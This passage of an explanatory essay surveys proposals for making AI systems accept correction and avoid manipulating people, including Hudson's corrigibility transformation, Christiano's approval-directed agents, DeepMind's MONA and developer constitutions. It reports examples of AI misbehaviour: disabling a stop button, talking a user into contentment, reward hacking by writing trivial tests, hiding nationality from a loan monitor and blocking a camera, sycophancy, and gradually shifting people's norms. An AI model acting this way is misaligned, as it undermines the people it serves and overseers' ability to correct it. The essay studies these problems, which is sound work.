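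Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values as a whole, because it is simpler and because a near miss might be recoverable. But he has become more pessimistic about reaching it by trial and error, since the visible signs of a flaw may disappear before the flaw does. Wilbin, summarising an interview with him, reports that he calls his own plan "extremely dangerous" and would rather companies slowed down.

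### Predicting the score without corrections

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* leaves the original goal in place and changes how the system is rewarded for pursuing it. It has three steps:

1. The designer gives the system a way to reject any correction at no cost, so that each choice consists of an action and a decision to accept or reject corrections.
2. For each action, the system predicts how well the original goal would do in the long run if it rejected all corrections.
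3. The system's reward for the present step is that prediction, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts corrections. It doesn't count later rewards.

Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 points and stopping halfway is worth 0. The woman will tell the assistant to stop, and it could disconnect her stop button for a penalty of 2 points. The bonus is 0.1 points.

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
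| Do the job and reject corrections | 10 | 10 |
| Do the job and accept corrections | 0 | 10.1 |
| Disconnect the button and reject corrections | 8 | 8 |
| Disconnect the button and accept corrections | 8 | 8.1 |

Under the original goal, an assistant that couldn't reject corrections would disconnect the button. If it can reject them without losing anything, it has no reason to sacrifice anything to block them another way. Under the transformed goal, rejecting corrections this way is still better than disconnecting the button, but the bonus makes accepting them slightly better than rejecting them, so the assistant does the job and stops when she says so.

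Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would be the same whether or not corrections sent through the proper channel took effect. He proves that transforming a goal makes it corrigible, provided the original goal doesn't value avoiding corrections for its own sake. He also proves that, until a correction arrives, the system performs as well with the transformed goal as with the original. The second proof assumes that the rest of the world, including people, responds to the system's actions in the same way whatever its goal is. An extension covers any new systems that the first system creates, if the designer can identify them and give the first system a way to reject corrections to them too.

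He tested the method in two simple grid worlds. In one, a system had to cross squares that could send it authorised or unauthorised shutdown commands, and it could disable either kind. Under the transformed goal, it usually disabled only the unauthorised ones, as intended, while the alternatives he tried almost never did. The other tested whether a system would accept a new goal about picking fruit. The transformation again came closest to the intended behaviour, although a large reward for accepting the change also did well. The paper's 2026 conference abstract, also titled *Corrigibility Transformation*, reports corrigible behaviour in language models that wrote code. Hudson applied the method to those models through the prompt, without retraining them.

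The proof covers manipulation meant to prevent a correction, as long as the manipulation uses time or some other resource. An assistant that spends an hour talking the woman out of pressing the button gains nothing for that hour. But Hudson notes that the method gives the assistant no reason to avoid interference that uses no resources, and adding a reassuring phrase to a message it was going to send anyway might use none.

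The transformation does not prevent manipulation that serves the original goal. If that goal is the woman's satisfaction, persuading her to accept the hum scores 9.1 and silencing it scores 4.1, because the transformation deliberately keeps the system's other behaviour the same. She can still tell the assistant to stop, but once it has persuaded her, she won't want to. Hudson says that keeping people informed should be handled in the original goal. He also acknowledges that a system may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it.

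### Ranking obedience and truth above the task

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a single stream of rewards can't meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every setting if the system adds up future rewards. Hudson's system avoids this result by counting only the present step. Nayebi keeps the longer horizon and gives the system five separate objectives, in order of priority:

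1. Wait for the person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task well.

The system adds the five scores, but the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure higher on the list. Suppose the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10 points, avoiding irreversible effects has a weight of 41, and truthfulness has a weight of 50. Truthfulness scores +1 if every statement is true and −1 otherwise, so a single lie lowers the total by 100. Lying could gain at most 61 points, 20 on the task and 41 on reversibility. Unlike the machine in an assistance game, this system waits even if it is certain what the person wants.

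Nayebi proves that, in a single round of the off-switch game, a system following the best policy always waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and limits its impact before it considers the task. A second theorem covers many rounds and any copies the system makes of itself. If the system has learned its objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the probability of a violation stays within a limit that depends on the size of those errors. The theorems don't cover a system whose objectives a hacker has replaced. Nayebi proves that no method can determine, for every such system, whether it will ever misbehave, although one can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. He also says the framework isn't ready to use on current language models.

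The truthfulness objective covers more manipulation than Hudson's method does, since it stops the assistant from telling the woman that a builder is coming when none is. But the man who told his friend only about plane crashes would satisfy it, because every crash was real. Nayebi answers that the fourth objective blocks true but misleading statements if they lead towards irreversible outcomes. That would probably stop an assistant from using selective facts to get the woman to sell her house. It would be less likely to stop one from using them to make her content with the hum, since the off switch would still work and she could start minding it again.

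A designer could add her preferences to the list of things the system must leave as they would have been without it, but the breathing machine would then cause the same trouble as it did for Harms. Nayebi's proof that the system benefits people also assumes that the woman will stop the assistant whenever she can expect to be worse off. An assistant that tells her only selected facts can leave her content to let it continue.

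## Designs that rely on the person's own judgement

The man who told his friend only about plane crashes never lied to her, so a rule against lying would not have stopped him. She would probably have stopped him if she had seen how he picked his stories. Some designers therefore leave manipulation undefined and have the system work out what the person would think of each action before it acts.

### Hugh and Arthur

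*Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014) describes an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating. It has no further goal, so if it plans a year ahead, it does so because Hugh would approve of that.

Suppose the woman with the hum rates her assistant's actions from 0 to 10.

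| | Her considered rating beforehand | Her rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the hum | 8 | 8 |
| Talk her into not minding | 1 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 |

An assistant built like Arthur silences the hum because it acts on the judgement she held beforehand, whereas one trained on the ratings she gives afterwards persuades her to accept the hum.

The approval-directed assistant also handles the breathing machine case. It can predict that she would want to hear what it has found out, so it tells her. Once she knows, she would give silencing the hum a low rating, so it leaves the hum alone. It always goes by what she would approve of now, even if that differs from her original wish.

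In *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay that shares its title with the paper by Soares and colleagues, Christiano argues that such an agent would accept correction without any special mechanism. It turns off when its overseer presses the button because that is what she wants at that moment. It doesn't need to be uncertain about her goals, as the machine in an assistance game does, and nobody has to balance the payoffs of being shut down.

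The assistant doesn't need a very accurate picture of the woman either. *Act based agents*, another of Christiano's essays, points out that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. Christiano thinks manipulation is similar. If the assistant is considering a remark because it would mislead her, it should have little trouble predicting that she would object. By contrast, a system that accepts correction only because it shares her long-term values will work against her if it has learned those values slightly wrong.

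Christiano adds that such agents should become more correctable over time. An assistant with a distorted picture of the woman's preferences still knows that she would like the picture to be accurate, so it helps her correct it. If it builds a successor, it tries to give the successor her actual preferences rather than its distorted copy of them. Christiano calls this a *basin of attraction*, in which designs that start near enough to the right one tend to move towards it. He compares alignment to walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas other researchers often picture it as walking on a balance beam.

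Yudkowsky objected that avoiding manipulation may seem easy only to humans. Christiano replied that recognising deception is easier than devising it, so a system that can deceive people should also be able to tell when it is doing so. This seems plausible for outright deception, but less convincing when the person has no settled view about how she wants her mind to change.

### The billionaire's valet

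Stuart Armstrong concentrates on those cases in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). He imagines an ageing billionaire who wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photograph albums to help him decide. The billionaire doesn't have time to look through them all, so the valet could settle the matter by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. It would be much better to choose a representative selection, or to ask what the billionaire cares about and choose pictures relevant to it.

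Armstrong then makes the case harder by supposing that the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also values flattery and would admit it with a little coaxing. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him, or what the valet should do if only a manipulative conversation would bring out the truth. Alternatively, the billionaire may be growing senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremember what he was like then. The valet could then serve the billionaire's present wishes, the wishes he had in his prime, or the wishes he wrongly remembers having.

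In the last version, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could stress low administrative costs, helping animals, or helping people close to home. Any of these lessons would fit the billionaire's vague ideas, but each would leave him with different values.

Armstrong concludes that a list of forbidden techniques can't define corrigibility, because a system that can convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour doesn't need threats or tricks. Judging the system would require comparing where the person ends up with where they ought to end up, and that requires knowing what people really value. Armstrong says corrigibility adds little once a system knows this, but he still thinks weaker versions could serve as training wheels.

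In the comments below Armstrong's post, Christiano answered that a conversation should be judged by its purpose, however pleasant it is. He would not want his AI to try to change his values without his knowledge. So he would ask it what it was trying to achieve, and if it said "to get you to believe X", he would tell it to stop. To hide its aim, it would have to lie, and then lie again to keep its answers consistent. Repeated questioning should therefore distinguish a system that accepts correction from one that is maintaining an elaborate set of lies.

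Armstrong replied that a system can easily mislead people with true answers. For example, the valet could say that he was doing his best to help the billionaire write his will. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the valet's motive could settle the charity case. In his view, the valet may stress administrative costs if the billionaire is frugal, but not if he does it because costs are easy for him to check. Ideally, the valet would describe the different ways to make the case and ask which the billionaire would endorse. Shah admitted that testing for motives would be hard.

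### An honest adviser with a bias

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, raised a harder objection in the same exchange. Suppose an AI openly tells Christiano that he should perhaps value X, and offers to present the arguments for and against. The AI is completely honest, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument. It also works hard to explain things clearly, which makes it very convincing. Christiano could question it for as long as he likes, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a mistaken value.

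Dai asked whether a system that has changed Christiano's views should obey the original Christiano or the current one. If it obeys the original, nothing pulls it back to his views. If it obeys the current one, there may be a basin of attraction, but it moves whenever the system changes his mind.

Christiano chose to rely on the current user's judgement. He accepted that the system would influence the user's values, and said it should do so in the way the user wants. People also make moral mistakes when they think alone, and he wasn't hoping for an AI that would make such mistakes impossible. Dai feared that small errors about how someone wants to change could grow into large ones. He also pointed out that many people have little idea how they want their values to develop, so the system's default behaviour would largely decide it for them.

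Their positions moved closer together. Christiano agreed that protecting people from this kind of drift is a separate problem that corrigibility doesn't solve and should be listed as one, but he considered it less urgent. He suggested that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries may have altered people's values, without their endorsement, more than AI will. Dai expected that AI systems would eventually carry most conversations between people, which no earlier technology has done.

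Dai seems right that the basin of attraction is less protective than it sounds. It gives the system a reason to correct its model of the woman, but that model could still be accurate after the system has changed her.

### Approval before the act and after it

An AI system that seeks a person's approval can manipulate them to get it. Judging an action by what the person would have said beforehand removes one danger, because the action can't change their answer.

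Even if the assistant asks her before acting, it can still influence her judgement through how it describes the action. If it writes its own proposals and trains on her ratings of them, it can learn to make a bad plan sound attractive. This can change what she thinks the plan will do without changing what she wants done about the hum.

A search for the highest rating also tends to find the overseer's mistakes. Suppose that, even after long thought, Hugh mistakenly gives one action in a thousand a 10. If Arthur compares ten actions, there is about a 1 per cent chance that they include one of these mistakes. If it compares ten thousand, it will find about ten, and it will prefer them to any good action rated 9.

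*In defense of maximization* suggests having other AI systems help the overseer. Systems as capable as the one under review could look for misunderstandings and state the strongest objections, or argue for rival proposals while the overseer moderates. Slightly weaker systems could look for faults in the approval process before anyone uses it, since some faults would ruin the process immediately. This should catch many bad proposals, but the helpers must be trustworthy enough to report what they find.

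Nobody has shown how to build a very capable agent of this kind. Christiano hoped to build one using *iterated distillation and amplification*, in which people work with AI helpers to supervise the training of the next, more capable system. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) discusses such agents for readers who doubt that method, and warns that the idea sounds much simpler than it is.

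### Rewarding plans that look good in advance

A training method from Google DeepMind puts part of the idea into practice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as the present one. Under MONA, the system chooses each action to maximise

r₀ + A₀

where r₀ is the immediate reward and A₀ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for later steps. The system therefore learns to act with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, who helped to develop the method, describes it as optimising actions against a person's sense of whether they are generally good.

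Suppose the assistant talks to the woman on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, praising hums as restful earns 3 points, including her approval, and a straight answer earns 5. But the praise makes her easier to please, so the assistant can earn 10 points on Tuesday, compared with 6 after a straight answer. Ordinary training with no discount adds up both days and favours the praise by 13 points to 11. MONA favours the straight answer because it judges Monday's choice only by Monday's points.

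Farquhar and colleagues call the Monday strategy *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two steps are necessary for the high score. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA system has a control incentive on its present reward and approval but on no later state or reward. The system still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. They say that the method can't prevent sycophancy, in which a single flattering answer is enough.

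That is a serious limit for present chatbots, whose standard training already rewards one answer at a time.

### Three tests of the method

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, and gave both methods the same supervision:

- *Writing tests and code.* A language model turned a request into a set of tests, then wrote a program and earned reward if it passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on the held-back tests.
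- *Reviewing loan applications.* A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't notice. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
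- *Pushing boxes past a camera.* A simulated robot was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. A robot that planned many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA robot pushed in one.

The monitor may have done little to cause the hiding in the loan task. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. They also tried a task in which two models bid at auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the models to collude over several auctions, but the collusion never became stable, so the task couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

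None of these tasks involves changing what a person wants. They support the claim that MONA removes the incentive to set up a later reward. A system would also need that incentive to slowly reshape somebody's preferences.

In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after the act. They had a separate, frozen copy of the model finish each loan review, and used its score as approval for the rewritten application. The frozen copy responded to the application's tone, so even with short-sighted training, the model being trained quickly learned to convey nationality through tone again.

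They therefore recommend that overseers predict how useful an action will be without seeing how it turns out. In the safest version, which is also the most restrictive, the overseer approves only steps she could follow up herself. Overseers could hand the prediction to a research team or a betting market, though traders who spotted the hidden nationality might bet on a high score without saying why. At the other extreme, the overseer watches the whole plan unfold and scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

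Liang and colleagues have moved in the opposite direction. Their method, as Farquhar and colleagues describe it, shows evaluators a simulation of what an answer leads to, so that flattery no longer impresses them. Evaluators are easier to flatter when they judge in advance, but when they judge by results, an AI can win their approval by manipulating them over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues prefer advance judgement, with other methods to deal with flattery, because they expect single bad steps to be easier to detect.

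### What the method costs, and a partial replication

A system that learns only from plans its overseer can appreciate will miss good plans whose value she doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which in 2016 played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. But they prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval is perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval is based on how well that expert could expect to do from that point. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still mostly detect and repair reward hacking in them.

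In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval in the camera task with approval learned from examples. One simple model predicted whether an action was part of the intended behaviour, another whether it was part of cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two predictions.

| | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
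| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data that the original team released, so they aren't an independent replication. The learned-approval run is new, but Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. The robot failed at most of what it tried, so it may have avoided cheating either because the approval guided it well or because it had learned to do very little. Heath raises this problem himself, and a longer run could show which explanation is right. Real overseers are also learned and imperfect, so the good results with exact approval are so far only weak evidence of how the method would work with people.

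### What she would want after thinking it over

If people's present judgement is too easy to sway, a designer can rely instead on the judgement they would reach after more thought. *Abstract approval-direction* defines the value of an action as how good the operator would consider it "upon reflection". A designer could define manipulation the same way. A system manipulates the woman if it pushes her away from what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and gives her good counsel if it moves her towards that conclusion. Telling her about the breathing machine would then count as good counsel, but telling her a soothing lie wouldn't.

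Nobody knows what conclusions such reflection would reach, or whether it would always reach the same ones. The order in which the person reads the arguments might affect the result, and someone who thought for an unlimited time might go mad. Byrnes has raised some of these doubts, and asks whether a system that served the person's idealised self would still obey the actual person when the two disagreed. A system could override nearly any objection by claiming that the person would eventually agree.

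Christiano's version requires much less of the operator. She only has to judge whether one action is sensible, rather than work out her ideal future. To do so, she needs to know only what the system knows. If one of two boxes holds a diamond and the system can't tell which, she can judge its choice without knowing either. This makes reflection more manageable, but it is still very demanding when the system knows far more than she does. Christiano's version also leaves open what she should conclude about an action whose main effect is to change her values.

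### A vote among possible selves

The Alignment Research Center's proposal lets a person's possible future selves judge each action together, rather than idealising one self. It comes from an appendix to the center's report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting AI systems to reveal what they know. In one alignment researcher's tentative reconstruction, the person chooses a near-term successor she trusts, who may be herself next week or an AI she trusts more. That successor chooses the next, and so on. Each of them can consult an AI that answers clear questions honestly.

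Suppose the woman's assistant can silence the hum, talk her into not minding it, or do nothing. Each action would lead to a different future self, and the three selves have equal votes on whether an action is acceptable. If only the self who results from an action judged it, persuasion would pass, because the persuaded self is content. With all three voting, it fails by two to one, because the other two never heard the persuasion and won't like what they learn about it.

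Telling her the truth does better in the vote, because a self who never heard about the breathing machine can ask what she would have learned and would presumably be glad to be told. The vote can therefore distinguish the news from the soothing talk, even though both change her mind in the same direction.

A bad choice of weights can undo this protection. If the assistant could persuade her in a hundred slightly different ways and silence the hum in only one, giving every action equal weight would let a hundred persuaded selves outvote the rest. The designer must also decide which selves to leave out because they hold crazy beliefs or became who they are in an unacceptable way, which again raises much of the question of what counts as manipulation.

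The researcher who reconstructed the proposal hopes people could hand their votes to a trustworthy AI before AI systems become capable enough to defeat a purely human vote. He also recalls that at least one person who studied the proposal further came to think the problem was harder than the appendix suggests.

### Rules that developers write down

Developers of current chatbots also rely on judgement, but much of it is the model's own. They write a document describing how the model should behave, then train the model to apply it.

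In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. The models should consider what the person wants now, the aim behind the request and any standards the person would take for granted. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise tells its models to follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

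The constitution permits the model to influence people with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It adds that if the model would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, since revised, tells the model not to pursue its own agenda or steer users towards it through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis.

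Both would catch the friend with the plane crashes, who emphasised selected facts for his own ends and would hardly have wanted to explain his method. The woman with the hum is a harder case, because an assistant that changes her mind to please her could claim that its only agenda is her satisfaction. The disclosure check should work better here if the assistant recognises that she would object to its soothing talk. It is less effective against the heroin dealer, who discloses everything, so the constitution needs its separate instruction to care about people's long-term wellbeing.

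There is little evidence on compliance. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, but the rule didn't prevent the failure. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations from 2024 and 2025, so their results can't show how well models follow the 2026 constitution. To measure compliance properly, researchers would have to put models in situations where they could gain from manipulation.

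### Norms that move

Byrnes's main worry applies even to a system that follows such rules sincerely. He considers an AI that wants people to feel happy and also takes pride in respecting their wishes and following their norms. If it only wanted people to feel happy, it might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Respect for people's wishes is supposed to prevent this, but the system might gradually shift the norms it follows.

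Suppose people's attitude to some practice runs from 0, where they reject it, to 100, where they embrace it. They start at 0, approve any change of up to 2 points, and get used to each change before the next. After thirty 2-point changes they are at 60, although at the start they would have refused anything above 2. They approved each change honestly and in advance. This can happen even if the AI system discloses every step and doesn't plan beyond the current one.

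The vote among possible selves might catch this drift, but only if it includes selves from branches that split off before the drift began. The voters will drift too if the system holds a new vote at each step and counts only the selves the person could still become.

Byrnes can also imagine a more hopeful outcome, in which an AI that cared about respecting people noticed that its actions were steadily shifting their norms, regarded the whole pattern as bad, and stopped. To do this, it would have to judge long courses of action as well as single steps. Byrnes doesn't know whether it would, and is looking for a design that is easier to reason about. Asking people at the start about the whole 60 points would be simpler, but they might reject changes they would later be right to welcome.
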